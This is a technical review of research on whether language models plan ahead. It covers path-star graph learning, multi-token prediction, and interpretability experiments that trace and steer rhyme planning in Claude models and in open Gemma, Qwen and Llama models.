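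The experimenters trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, a model with a different design, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fit their training examples perfectly. On new graphs of exactly the same shape, with d paths, their accuracy was about 1/d, because they picked a path at random and followed it to the end. When the experimenters supplied a random first node, the models followed the path from that node nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

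This differs from the common complaint that small errors build up as a model writes. A model with a 1% chance of error per token has only about a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without a mistake. That model may have learned a good plan that it sometimes fails to carry out, whereas the model in the path-star task never learned how to choose the path.

The puzzle becomes easy if the model writes the path in reverse, as 8, 2, 5, 7. Each node has only one incoming link, so every step, including the first, is a single lookup. Even small models trained from scratch then solve it. A transformer can therefore carry out the steps, and the hard part is getting it to do so internally before it writes the first one.

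Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that stories pose the same problem. A novelist may invent a character's past so that it can later resolve a conflict. A model that is always given the past before it predicts the resolution could learn to derive the resolution from the past without learning to choose a past that will be useful.

### Changing the training

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes how much we can conclude about next-token training from the path-star result. In Frydenlund's experiments, an ordinary model failed even on graphs with nine nodes, but modest changes made the task learnable. One such change was to hide some of the correct answer tokens during training or replace them with random ones.

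If the 5 in the example above is missing when the model has to predict 2, the model can't look up the link from 5, but it can find 2 by tracing back one step from the goal. This is a shorter version of the problem it faces at the start, and learning it makes the longer version easier. On this account, the original task is hard because the model has no easier versions to learn from. Frydenlund calls the broader conjecture about planning "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", though the improvements faded as the graphs grew.

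Another approach is to train the model to predict several tokens at once. For k tokens, the loss becomes

L = −(1/T) Σ_t (1/k) Σ_{m=1}^{k} log P_m(x_{t+m} | x_1, …, x_t)

where T is the length of the text and P_m comes from a separate output component, or head, for the token m places ahead. After training, the model can write one token at a time as usual, using only the first head. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used a version of this method.

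Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested multi-token prediction on star graphs with two paths of five nodes in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). Ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy, while training the model to predict two tokens at once reached 100% with half a million examples. Multi-token prediction also helped on trees that branch at every step, where the model can't use the Clever Hans cheat, so the method's advantage doesn't come only from blocking that shortcut.

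They worked out how a simplified two-layer transformer solves a small graph. Take the links 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, followed by the goal 0 and the start 3. The model has to write 6 next:

1. In the first layer, each position copies information from the position just before it. The final 3 picks up the goal, 0. In the link 6→0, the 0 picks up the 6.
2. In the second layer, the final position looks for the 0 among the links and reads the 6 stored there.

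This is a small case of backward planning, since the model uses the goal to find the step that leads to it. The model doesn't learn this method from ordinary next-token training because the second layer at first averages over all positions. The correct answer, 6, is never in the position just before the start node, so the gradient reduces the first layer's attention to that position. With two-token training, the second head has to predict the goal, which is always in that position. This trains the first layer to attend to the previous position, and the second layer can then learn the rest. The proof covers only the simplified model, but Huang and colleagues saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five paths.

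Other results on graphs of that size are less encouraging. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens at once failed on graphs with five paths of five nodes. Only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved the task perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several multi-token methods made models worse at predicting the immediate next token. It raises the concern that these methods may teach a model only about the near future, and proposes training a model to predict its own next internal state instead.

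Training on several tokens may also improve results without much change in how far ahead a model looks. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compared next-token and multi-token training on graphs with two correct paths and one decoy. With multi-token training, accuracy rose from 60% to 85% on longer paths but fell from 92% to 88% on shorter ones. They then measured how much a summary of the model's activations on the prompt revealed about its activations at each later step, and found no consistent difference between the two kinds of model.

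On the short paths, both kinds of model held more information about the second node they had to find than about the first, as you would expect if they worked back from the goal. In an artificial grammar, where local rules mattered most, information about later steps fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. These measurements are correlations, so they can't show that the models used the information. But they suggest that ordinary next-token training can produce look-ahead when the task requires it.

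Planning is probably easier to learn through next-token training on natural language than on the path-star graph, because language has many easier versions of the problem. A noun affects the article one word before it, and a rhyme affects the last few words of a line more than the first few. A model can learn to look one word ahead, predict better as a result, and then learn to look further. Still, the path-star result suggests that training won't necessarily teach a network to carry out a plan, even if the network is able to.

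### Does constant time per token rule out planning?

Kambhampati and colleagues object that constant time per token rules out principled reasoning. This objection concerns the model's design rather than its training. A forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the next token is easy or hard to work out. Some problems need more steps as they grow, so for any fixed network, some instances will be too large to solve in one pass.

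This limits the size of the problems the model can solve, but it can still plan within that limit. Frydenlund cites a proof that the number of layers needed to trace a path-star graph grows only with the logarithm of the path's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of layers. Many everyday plans need even less computation. To find a rhyme for "grab it" that suits a carrot, a model has to retrieve words with the right sound and favour those related to the topic, and it could do both with associations it learned in training. Maar and colleagues have this sort of heuristic planning in mind in their reply.

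Huang and colleagues' harder tasks show that one could easily mistake a training problem for a limit on time per token. In 3-SAT, the model has to set variables to true or false so that a list of logical conditions all hold. It has to find a full solution before it writes the first value, and no known method solves every large case quickly. Ordinary training gave 10.4% accuracy, while training on seven tokens at once gave 87.5%. Both models wrote their answers one token at a time, so the improvement can't have come from more time per token. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the gain was much smaller, from 60.3% to 64.9%.

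### Learning from its own mistakes

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard for a model to learn, so models may learn it only after simpler ways of reducing the loss. This could explain why they see more planning in larger models. They also think teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan. Suppose a model fails to anticipate "accountant" and gives "a" too much probability. The loss increases for that one token, but the model is then given the correct "an" and can still predict "accountant".

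In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes a whole response, receives a reward for it, and becomes more likely to write responses that score well. If it writes "a" and the best noun turns out to need "an", it must either make a grammatical mistake or use a less suitable noun, which can lower the reward for the entire response. Hanna and Ameisen propose that this may encourage planning more than next-token training does, but they did not test it.

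Dong and colleagues found that probes predict more about the responses of instruction-tuned models than about those of base models, which is compatible with this idea. But instruction tuning usually includes training on example answers as well as reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes. A direct test would start from one model, train some copies with reinforcement learning and others with the same amount of teacher-forced training, and compare how often suppressing a goal word changes the words before it.

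## How does Claude write towards a rhyme?

Anthropic recounts that the researchers who studied the carrot couplet set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't plan ahead. Instead, they found a representation of "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they changed that representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

### Tracing "rabbit" to the line break

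To find out where the word came from, Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph, a map of how a model's features lead from the prompt to one output token. They traced it in a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features replaces the MLP layers and error terms make up for its mistakes. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. The researchers discarded features that contributed little to the output token and grouped similar ones by hand.

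The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the carrot line, and the model wrote the most likely token at each step. The graph for "rabbit" has three main steps:

1. At "it", the end of the first line, features for words that rhyme with "it" become active.
2. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.
3. At "starving", the features from the line break activate others that make the model write "rabbit" next.

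The full graph is more complicated and also includes features for parts of the sound, such as a group for words that contain the "ab" of "grab".

Lindsey and colleagues think the "rabbit" features are the ordinary features for the word, much like those that become active when the model reads "rabbit", rather than features specific to planning. In another poem, where "green" was a goal word, they found a "green" feature that also responds to the word in many different contexts, even when it is misspelled.

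The line break is a convenient place to store a goal because it is the first position at which the model has read the whole first line. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to store other information at such places too. For example, features for harmful requests are often active at the line breaks after a user's message.

### Changing the last word

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. In one set of experiments, they kept the second line fixed up to "like a starving", changed features at the line break, and recorded what the model would write next. In another set, they made similar changes but let the model write the whole second line, with 500 samples per experiment. To suppress a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, usually minus ten times. The table gives their most common results.

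| Change at the line break | What follows "like a starving" | Last word of a newly written line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%, gift 1%, bit 1% |
| Suppress both, add "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
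| Suppress rhymes with "it" | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress rhymes with "it", add rhymes with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

The experiments with a fixed line are evidence of forward planning, because a representation at the line break affects a much later word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", nearly all of its probability went to "habit". "Like a starving habit" makes little sense, so the model can't have chosen "habit" just because it fitted the line so far. When they suppressed both words, neither was among the most likely continuations, and no other word came close to replacing them.

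The results also support the order of steps in the graph. Suppressing the rhyme features reduced the activity of the "rabbit" and "habit" features to less than a tenth of normal. The model then wrote "jaguar" or "cobra", which suit a line about hunger but don't rhyme. With the "ee" rhyme added, it wrote "chimpanzee", an animal name with the new sound.

Another experiment tested whether the line break matters. The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added the "green" feature at a single token, then measured how likely the line was to end in "green". They repeated this at different tokens, and the change had an effect only at the line break. If the "green" feature just made the model more inclined to write "green", adding it closer to the end of the line should have worked at least as well. The line break is therefore the planning site for this couplet, the position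 whose activations represent the planned word and drive the later output.

### Changing the words in between

This evidence would also fit a model that chose its rhyme early and then ignored it until the last word. To test whether the planned rhyme also shaped earlier words, which is called backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues made a second attribution graph, for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons that end in a noun, which in turn made "like" more probable. These comparison features are typically active just before phrases such as "like a".

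The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The change begins three words before the rhyme, and the new words suit the new ending. This meets Maar and colleagues' definition of successful backward planning. It also meets Hanna and Ameisen's stricter definition, since the representation of "rabbit" leads the model to write both the word and a context that makes the word fit.

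The "green" experiments give more evidence that the model writes towards a goal. After the fixed words "like a starving", the three most likely continuations all ended in "green", but their combined probability was only 41%. Two of them added a noun first, as in "like a starving gremlin green", which makes the ending a little less awkward. The model reached "green" more often when it could choose the words leading up to it. When it wrote the whole line, 73% of its lines ended in "green", such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green", even though the researchers had added the feature at only a third of the strength.

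Adding "green" also affected the topic of some lines. For example, "delighted by its orange-green sheen" mentions the colour but ends with a different word. The change in topic may account for some of the difference in wording, but it wouldn't alone explain why nearly three quarters of the lines ended in "green".

The newly written lines also show that "rabbit" is a less certain ending than it looks. The model ends the line with "rabbit" when it always takes the most likely token, but with random sampling and no changes to the features, only 22% of lines ended that way. Suppressing "rabbit" almost eliminated it as an ending, but the share of lines ending in "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%, while the share ending in "it" rose from 34% to 44%.

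Lines that end in "it", such as "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it", still made up 30% of the total when the researchers suppressed both goal words, so they seem to depend little on either. The model may have planned these lines using features that the transcoder doesn't have, or it may have improvised them. "It" can follow many verbs, so a model rhyming with "grab it" can choose the ending quite late.

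### From one couplet to other poems

Lindsey and colleagues then added the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "light", so a strong enough goal can override the rhyme. One of their listed successes ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal as well as the word.

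In these experiments the researchers supplied the goal word, so the 70% figure measures how well Claude 3.5 Haiku writes towards a goal it has been given, not how often it forms one itself. The best evidence of how often it forms one is that the researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. It's therefore unclear how common planning is, but this doesn't weaken the result for the carrot couplet, where the features were present and had the predicted effects.

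Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes. They claim only that planning seems to occur in the specific poems they show, though they think it is probably more widespread. One clear case is enough to show that a model can plan a rhyme, so this selection mainly weakens claims about what Claude usually does.

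### What the method could have missed

The replacement model may not work in the same way as the real one. Its error terms represent computation that the researchers can't interpret, and there is a good deal of it even in the graphs they chose to present. The graph alone is therefore weak evidence. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku are much stronger evidence, because they changed the real model's output in the ways the graph predicted. Some effects of one feature on another follow automatically from how the researchers make their changes, so the researchers rely mostly on the words the model writes.

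One weakness of those experiments is that setting a feature to minus ten times its normal value does more than remove it, and may put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. But most of the lines that Lindsey and colleagues show are grammatical and lead naturally to the new ending. If the changes had only disrupted the model, we would expect damaged or random text.

Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they can show that information travels from the line break to the end of the line, but not why the model attends to the line break. In another of the paper's experiments, features for the idea of an opposite worked partly by changing attention, which the graph couldn't show. The account of how Claude writes the couplet may therefore lack important steps, but the finding that the line break influences the words in between doesn't depend on knowing all of them.

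Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on the same model. But Maar and colleagues report that the planning circuits in the open models they studied parallel those in Haiku.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the carrot line to Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and more capable model. Their method uses two networks that start as copies of the model. One turns an activation vector into a short written description, and the other estimates the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both networks for accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that contain information about the activation.

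At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned "rabbit", along with "habit". That alone is not strong evidence of a plan. The descriptions often include false details, and this one referred to a request to fix a poem, which wasn't in the prompt. The network that writes them is also a capable language model, so it might infer "rabbit" from a trace of the carrot and the rhyme, just as a probe might.

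The researchers therefore edited the description and used it to steer the model. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then rebuilt a vector from each version. With Δ as the edited vector minus the original one, they replaced the activation h at the line break with

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α sets the strength of the change. At an α of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending its lines in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, however, and produced some odd lines, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

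This is evidence that activations at the line break influence the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it is weaker than the evidence for Haiku. The edit replaced the carrots with cheese as well as changing the goal word, so the model might have written "mouse" because the topic had changed. We also can't learn much about backward planning from this example, since "like a" suits a mouse as well as a rabbit. Opus 4.6 may even have seen the couplet in training and recalled the ending, because the couplet had been online since March 2025 and, without steering, the model completed it with exactly the same line as Haiku.

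Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation at the line break with the vector they had rebuilt from the edited description, scaled to the original length. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently led to "mouse" when they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The Haiku result supports Lindsey and colleagues' finding with a method that needs no transcoder and no unusually large activations.

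They suggest that the newer model may have responded less well because its plan has most effect at a different layer, because the plan is spread over several tokens, or because the rebuilt vector is too inaccurate. If the plan is spread out, the single planning site in Haiku may not be typical of later Claude models.

### "Fight" and "light" in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A couplet about a soldier gives clearer evidence of backward planning in a newer model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds a vector that tends to make the model write that token, either immediately or later. To do this, they measured how small changes in the activations at one position affect the final layer at that position and all later ones. They averaged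 over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the activation at the last layer and position t′. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that normally produces the model's output scores gives one vector per token. Averaging over many prompts is meant to pick out a general readiness to say a word, rather than effects specific to one text.

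Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The researchers then swapped only the strengths of the "fight" and "light" vectors in the activations. The model's next word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light".

Both endings rhyme with "night", so this experiment changes the goal word without changing the rhyme. The new word before the ending also suits the new goal, since "morning light" is a common phrase and "morning fight" is not. This result fits well with Hanna and Ameisen's idea of planning, and it doesn't depend on the carrot couplet or on attribution graphs.

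This experiment shows less about how far ahead the plan works. The researchers made the swap at every position, including the one just before "coming", so it doesn't show that a representation at the start of the line was enough to change the later words. The changed word also comes immediately before the rhyme. In the carrot couplet, the effect reached back three words, and a change at the line break alone was enough to redirect the ending.

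Gurnee and colleagues also tested a longer form, the sonnet. Across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active of these vectors at each position, except any for words the model was already likely to write next. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but still classified the sentiment of a text about as well as before. Its summaries and translations also became much worse. Writing a sonnet therefore seems to depend on concepts that the model represents but doesn't write down, though these could include the poem's subject or argument as well as its rhymes.

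## Do open models plan rhymes the same way?

Researchers outside Anthropic can download the weights of open models and check whether these models write couplets the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Several did so in 2026, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal and report it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models of up to 14 billion parameters often identify a rhyme early but hardly use it to choose the words leading up to it. Ma and Rui find a planning site at the line break in only one of 14 models. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) finds no sign of such a site in four small models.

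Most of these models seem to rhyme by looking back at the last word of the first line. The researchers' measurements agree more than their conclusions, which differ mainly on whether this counts as planning.

### Steering at the last word

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 series. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and most were tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The researchers chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ake", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They kept 20 of these lines for testing. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line, so each rate comes from 1,000 couplets.

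Without steering, larger models rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more reliably than base versions. Adding a steering vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, usually when the researchers added it in a lower layer. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had the original, and only the models worst at rhyming did so much less often. For the most capable models, a few example lines were enough to compute an effective vector.

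This is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because the last word of the first line also sets the rhyme. A model that used that word to pick a rhyme only at the end of the second line would respond to the vector in the same way.

In one example from Ma and Rui, replacing an activation was nearly the same as typing a different word into the prompt. They gave a Gemma 3 model the line "She wandered home alone into the dark" and, after the first layer, replaced the activation at "dark" with the one the model has for "night". The second line, which began "and then she", continued "saw a strange and eerie light". After one layer, the model can have computed almost nothing about the second line, and the activation contains little besides the word itself.

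Maar and colleagues reason that if a position held no representation of the planned rhyme, changing that position wouldn't change the rhyme predictably. But changing the cue also changes the rhyme predictably. They define forward planning as representing some property of the goal word early, and the sound of the first line's last word is such a property. Every model that rhymes has to represent that sound somewhere, so it isn't surprising that they found forward planning everywhere. Steering at the last word shows where the models get the rhyme from, but it can't show that they have chosen an ending by then.

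### Which models use the line break?

A change at the line break is a better test because it leaves the cue unchanged. If the rhyme still changes, the model must be getting the rhyme at least partly from the line break.

Ma and Rui ran this test with activation patching. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied the activations at one token from one line into the other, at every layer at once, and sampled 20 completions per pair. The table shows the share of completions that rhymed with the line the activations came from, for half of the models they tested.

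| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma 3 27B differs from the rest. When Ma and Rui patched its 62 layers one at a time, the last word had a strong influence in the early layers and lost most of it around layer 30. The line break gained influence at the same depth and peaked at 63% at layer 33. They call this a handoff, in which the line break takes over the rhyme from the last word and later positions read it from there. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, the last word kept its influence and the line break had almost none in any layer.

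They traced most of the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of these heads, when they operate at the line break, attend almost entirely to the last word. To isolate the route through the heads, Ma and Rui worked in two steps:

1. They ran the original line with only the last word's activations replaced, and saved what the five heads then wrote at the line break.
2. They ran the original line again without that replacement, and inserted only the saved outputs of the five heads.

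This changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the rate they got by replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect. Both figures come from only five pairs of lines, and at layer 33 the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, so the exact share is uncertain. The evidence for a difference between models is much stronger. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors, ten rhyme sounds and far more lines. Steering at the line break succeeded 85–95% of the time in the middle layers of Gemma 3 27B but had no detectable effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B.

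Maar and colleagues report much the same pattern. In their 23 models, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone can't explain this, since the effect appears in a 9-billion-parameter model but not in a 70-billion-parameter one. Nobody has yet identified what in Gemma's design or training explains it.

The smallest Gemma 2 model doesn't seem to store the rhyme at the line break. Jacopin tested Gemma 2 2B on pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third. Jacopin copied all the activations at the line break after that word, in every layer, from one poem into the other, and the model then wrote the fourth line. Only 11 of 1,260 lines used the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the copying. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of about 1.4%.

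### Is the line break a plan or a copy of the cue?

The activations at a line break can carry information about the rhyme that the model doesn't use. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the line break and compared them with probes on the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, the advantage of the line-break probes grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The largest Qwen3 and Llama models also showed a clear advantage, but patching the activations at their line breaks had no effect. Ma and Rui point out that a line break that attends strongly to the last word will pick up its sound whether or not the model uses that information later. In Gemma 2 2B, too, the activations at the line break differed between Jacopin's paired poems, but the difference had no effect on the rhyme.

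Ma and Rui leave open whether even Gemma 3 27B uses the line break to find the rhyme when it writes normally, or whether the line break matters only when someone inserts a different rhyme there. An experiment by Maar and colleagues partly answers this. They prevented the model from attending to the last word of the first line but left the line break visible. The rhyme could then reach the second line only through the line break, and the model still rhymed well. It also rhymed well when they hid the line break and left the last word visible. Its rhyming broke down only when they hid both.

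Gemma 3 27B thus has two routes to the rhyme, and either is enough. This experiment inserted nothing foreign, so the model can evidently use what it normally stores at the line break. But it may rely on the line break more than usual when the last word is hidden, and the experiment doesn't show how much it uses each route by default.

A feature in Gemma 2 9B suggests that the line break holds more than a second copy of the cue, which the model's use of the line break would not show by itself. Maar and colleagues found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, which is related to the transcoder and breaks a model's activations into features. The feature responds to words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, it also tends to be active at the line break after the first line but not at the one after the second, although both lines end in an "-ight" word. If it only recorded the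 latest sound, it should be active at both line breaks, so it seems to mark a rhyme that is still due.

Steering the feature there also changes how the model ends the next line. After a first line ending in "softly weep", Maar and colleagues steered the model at the line break from a feature for "-eep" towards the one for "-ight". The second line then ended in "-ight" in 832 of 1,000 samples, for example "Tears, unshed, held back by a will, strong and bright". Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature for "-ight" words, but it isn't noticeably active at line breaks, which is consistent with steering failing there.

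In these two Gemma models, the line break holds information about the upcoming rhyme. This is the closest parallel in open models to the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although Haiku's held particular words.

### Looking up the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 models produce a rhyme without using the line break. They had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so the couplets were unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. Qwen3 14B completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme, and about 80% if only the vowel had to match, as in "craze" and "page". For instance, it followed "Whispers of dread in the quietest breath" with "A shadow that creeps through the darkness of death".

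They then built feature circuits for up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In one couplet, the first line was "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and Qwen3 14B answered "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit works as follows:

1. At "stayed", features for the end of a line of verse are active, along with features for the sound "-ayed".
2. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
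3. Partway through, features that mark the approach of a line's end become active.
4. These make attention heads look back to the end of the first line, where the end-of-line features draw them in, and the heads bring the sound forward.
5. The sound stays active over the next few words and finally makes "laid" likely.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the circuit by changing its parts. Three tokens into the second line, they amplified the features that signal an approaching line end. Every model but the smallest then rhymed more than two words early, and some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed the same features, the larger models rhymed in fewer than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. The text stayed fluent, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop. Turning only five attention heads away from the end of the first line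 also made rhymes much rarer, though the effect was smaller.

This circuit looks a lot like improvisation. Hanna and Ameisen describe it as forward planning because features at the end of the first line cause the later rhyme. But those features respond to the sound of a word the model has just read, so the problem with steering at the last word applies here too. Changing "-ayed" to another sound there may only change the sound that the model later retrieves from that position.

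The lookup does come slightly before the rhyme. The features for an upcoming line end are typically active two to four tokens before it, early enough for the model to prepare a short phrase.

Gemma 2 9B also uses the rhyme mostly towards the end of a line, even though steering at the line break can change the rhyme. Maar and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line. They steered the model at the line break and studied four couplets at a point where the steered and unsteered versions diverge. One second line began "And stood for years, enduring". Without steering, the model was more likely to continue with "every trick", which rhymes with "brick". With steering towards "-ain", it was more likely to continue with "sun and rain".

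They then removed the steering but set the outputs of two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, to what they had been under steering. This alone recovered 59%, 66%, 89% and 93% of the shift in preference in the four couplets. The two heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break from every token of the second line, but they contribute much to the next word only at certain points, usually late in the line. The goal is available throughout the line, but the model seems to act on it mainly near the end.

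### Do the words in between lead to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues' findings seem to directly contradict those of Hanna and Ameisen. Both groups took second lines, removed the last word and had the model fill it in again. Maar and colleagues found that the remaining words favour the intended rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen found that they don't appreciably favour it.

Maar and colleagues also removed the first line, so that the text no longer showed that a rhyme was needed. All 23 models still produced a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led the models to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led them to the original one. Steering had therefore changed the words before the rhyme to suit the new ending. For example, after "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When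 steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line but, at its end, reversed the features for the original sound and amplified those for a new one. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, and in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a randomly sampled line would. The researchers then gave the steered model either its original second line or the new one, each without its last word. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after both, so the new words didn't seem to make the rhyme more likely.

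Maar and colleagues' test detects help from the words in between more easily than Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen's model still had access to the steered first line, so it could look up the new rhyme just before the last word, regardless of the words in between. This could hide a modest contribution from those words. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, which left the words in between as the only clue, so even a small contribution would show.

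Their test is also easy to pass. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" very likely, and "golden" alone may be enough. A model could retrieve the "-ight" rhyme three words before the end, write "golden light" and score well, even if the rhyme didn't influence how the line began. The regeneration rate doesn't show whether a model prepared for the rhyme over a whole line or a single word.

Both results fit a model that prepares its last phrase but not its whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found some direct evidence of this in a few Qwen3 14B couplets, where a feature for a particular word became active shortly before that word was due. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model finished the phrase "in the night". When they used such features to steer models through the openings of children's stories, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word, such as "had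 a recurring dream". But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and had a context that suited it.

Hanna and Ameisen also see a weak trend towards backward planning in their couplet results. Qwen3 8B and 14B were slightly better at producing the new rhyme after the new words than after the old ones. When steering was off, models returned to the original rhyme only about 60% of the time with the new words, compared with nearly 100% with the original words. This gap is only weak evidence that each set of words favours its own rhyme, because the researchers had selected couplets the models originally rhymed correctly, which raises the figure for the original words.

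Some evidence suggests that the rhyme can influence a line quite early in larger models. Maar and colleagues show a couplet by Gemma 3 27B in which steering the rhyme from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most likely second word of the line from "it" to "all". The probabilities as a whole were still similar at that point and diverged strongly only at a later comma. A lookup at the end of the line would not easily explain such an early change, but the model could also have learned which openings tend to follow a line ending in "-ight" without representing any ending for the new line.

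To test whether a model plans its rhyme from the start or looks it up late, researchers could hide the end of the first line from only the first half of the second line. This would not hurt a model that looks up its rhyme late, but a model that plans from the start would more often reach the end of the line and find that no rhyming word fits what it has written. None of these studies tried this. When Maar and colleagues hid tokens from Gemma 3 27B, they hid them from the entire second line.

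### An injected word in small models

The experiments on the smallest models followed Anthropic's method most closely, and they show that the results of steering can easily look like planning. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin used open cross-layer transcoders to steer Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. ("Prolepsis" is the paper's name for an early commitment that no later layer corrects.) These models rarely rhyme unless a prompt sets the pattern first, so Jacopin gave them four-line poems that stopped just before the final word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the unfinished fourth line was "And found a hidden passage".

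The experiment suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added one for "around", one token at a time. Making this change at almost every token left the probability of "around" near 0.00000005, but making it at the last token of the prompt raised the probability to 0.46. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same procedure raised the probability of another word, "that", to 0.78.

Like Anthropic's result for "green", this is a sharp effect at a single position. In Haiku that position is the line break, a whole line before the rhyme, but in these models it is the token immediately before the rhyme, which leaves no words in between to plan. Jacopin makes this correction in the paper's July 2026 revision and adds that the line break has no effect in either model.

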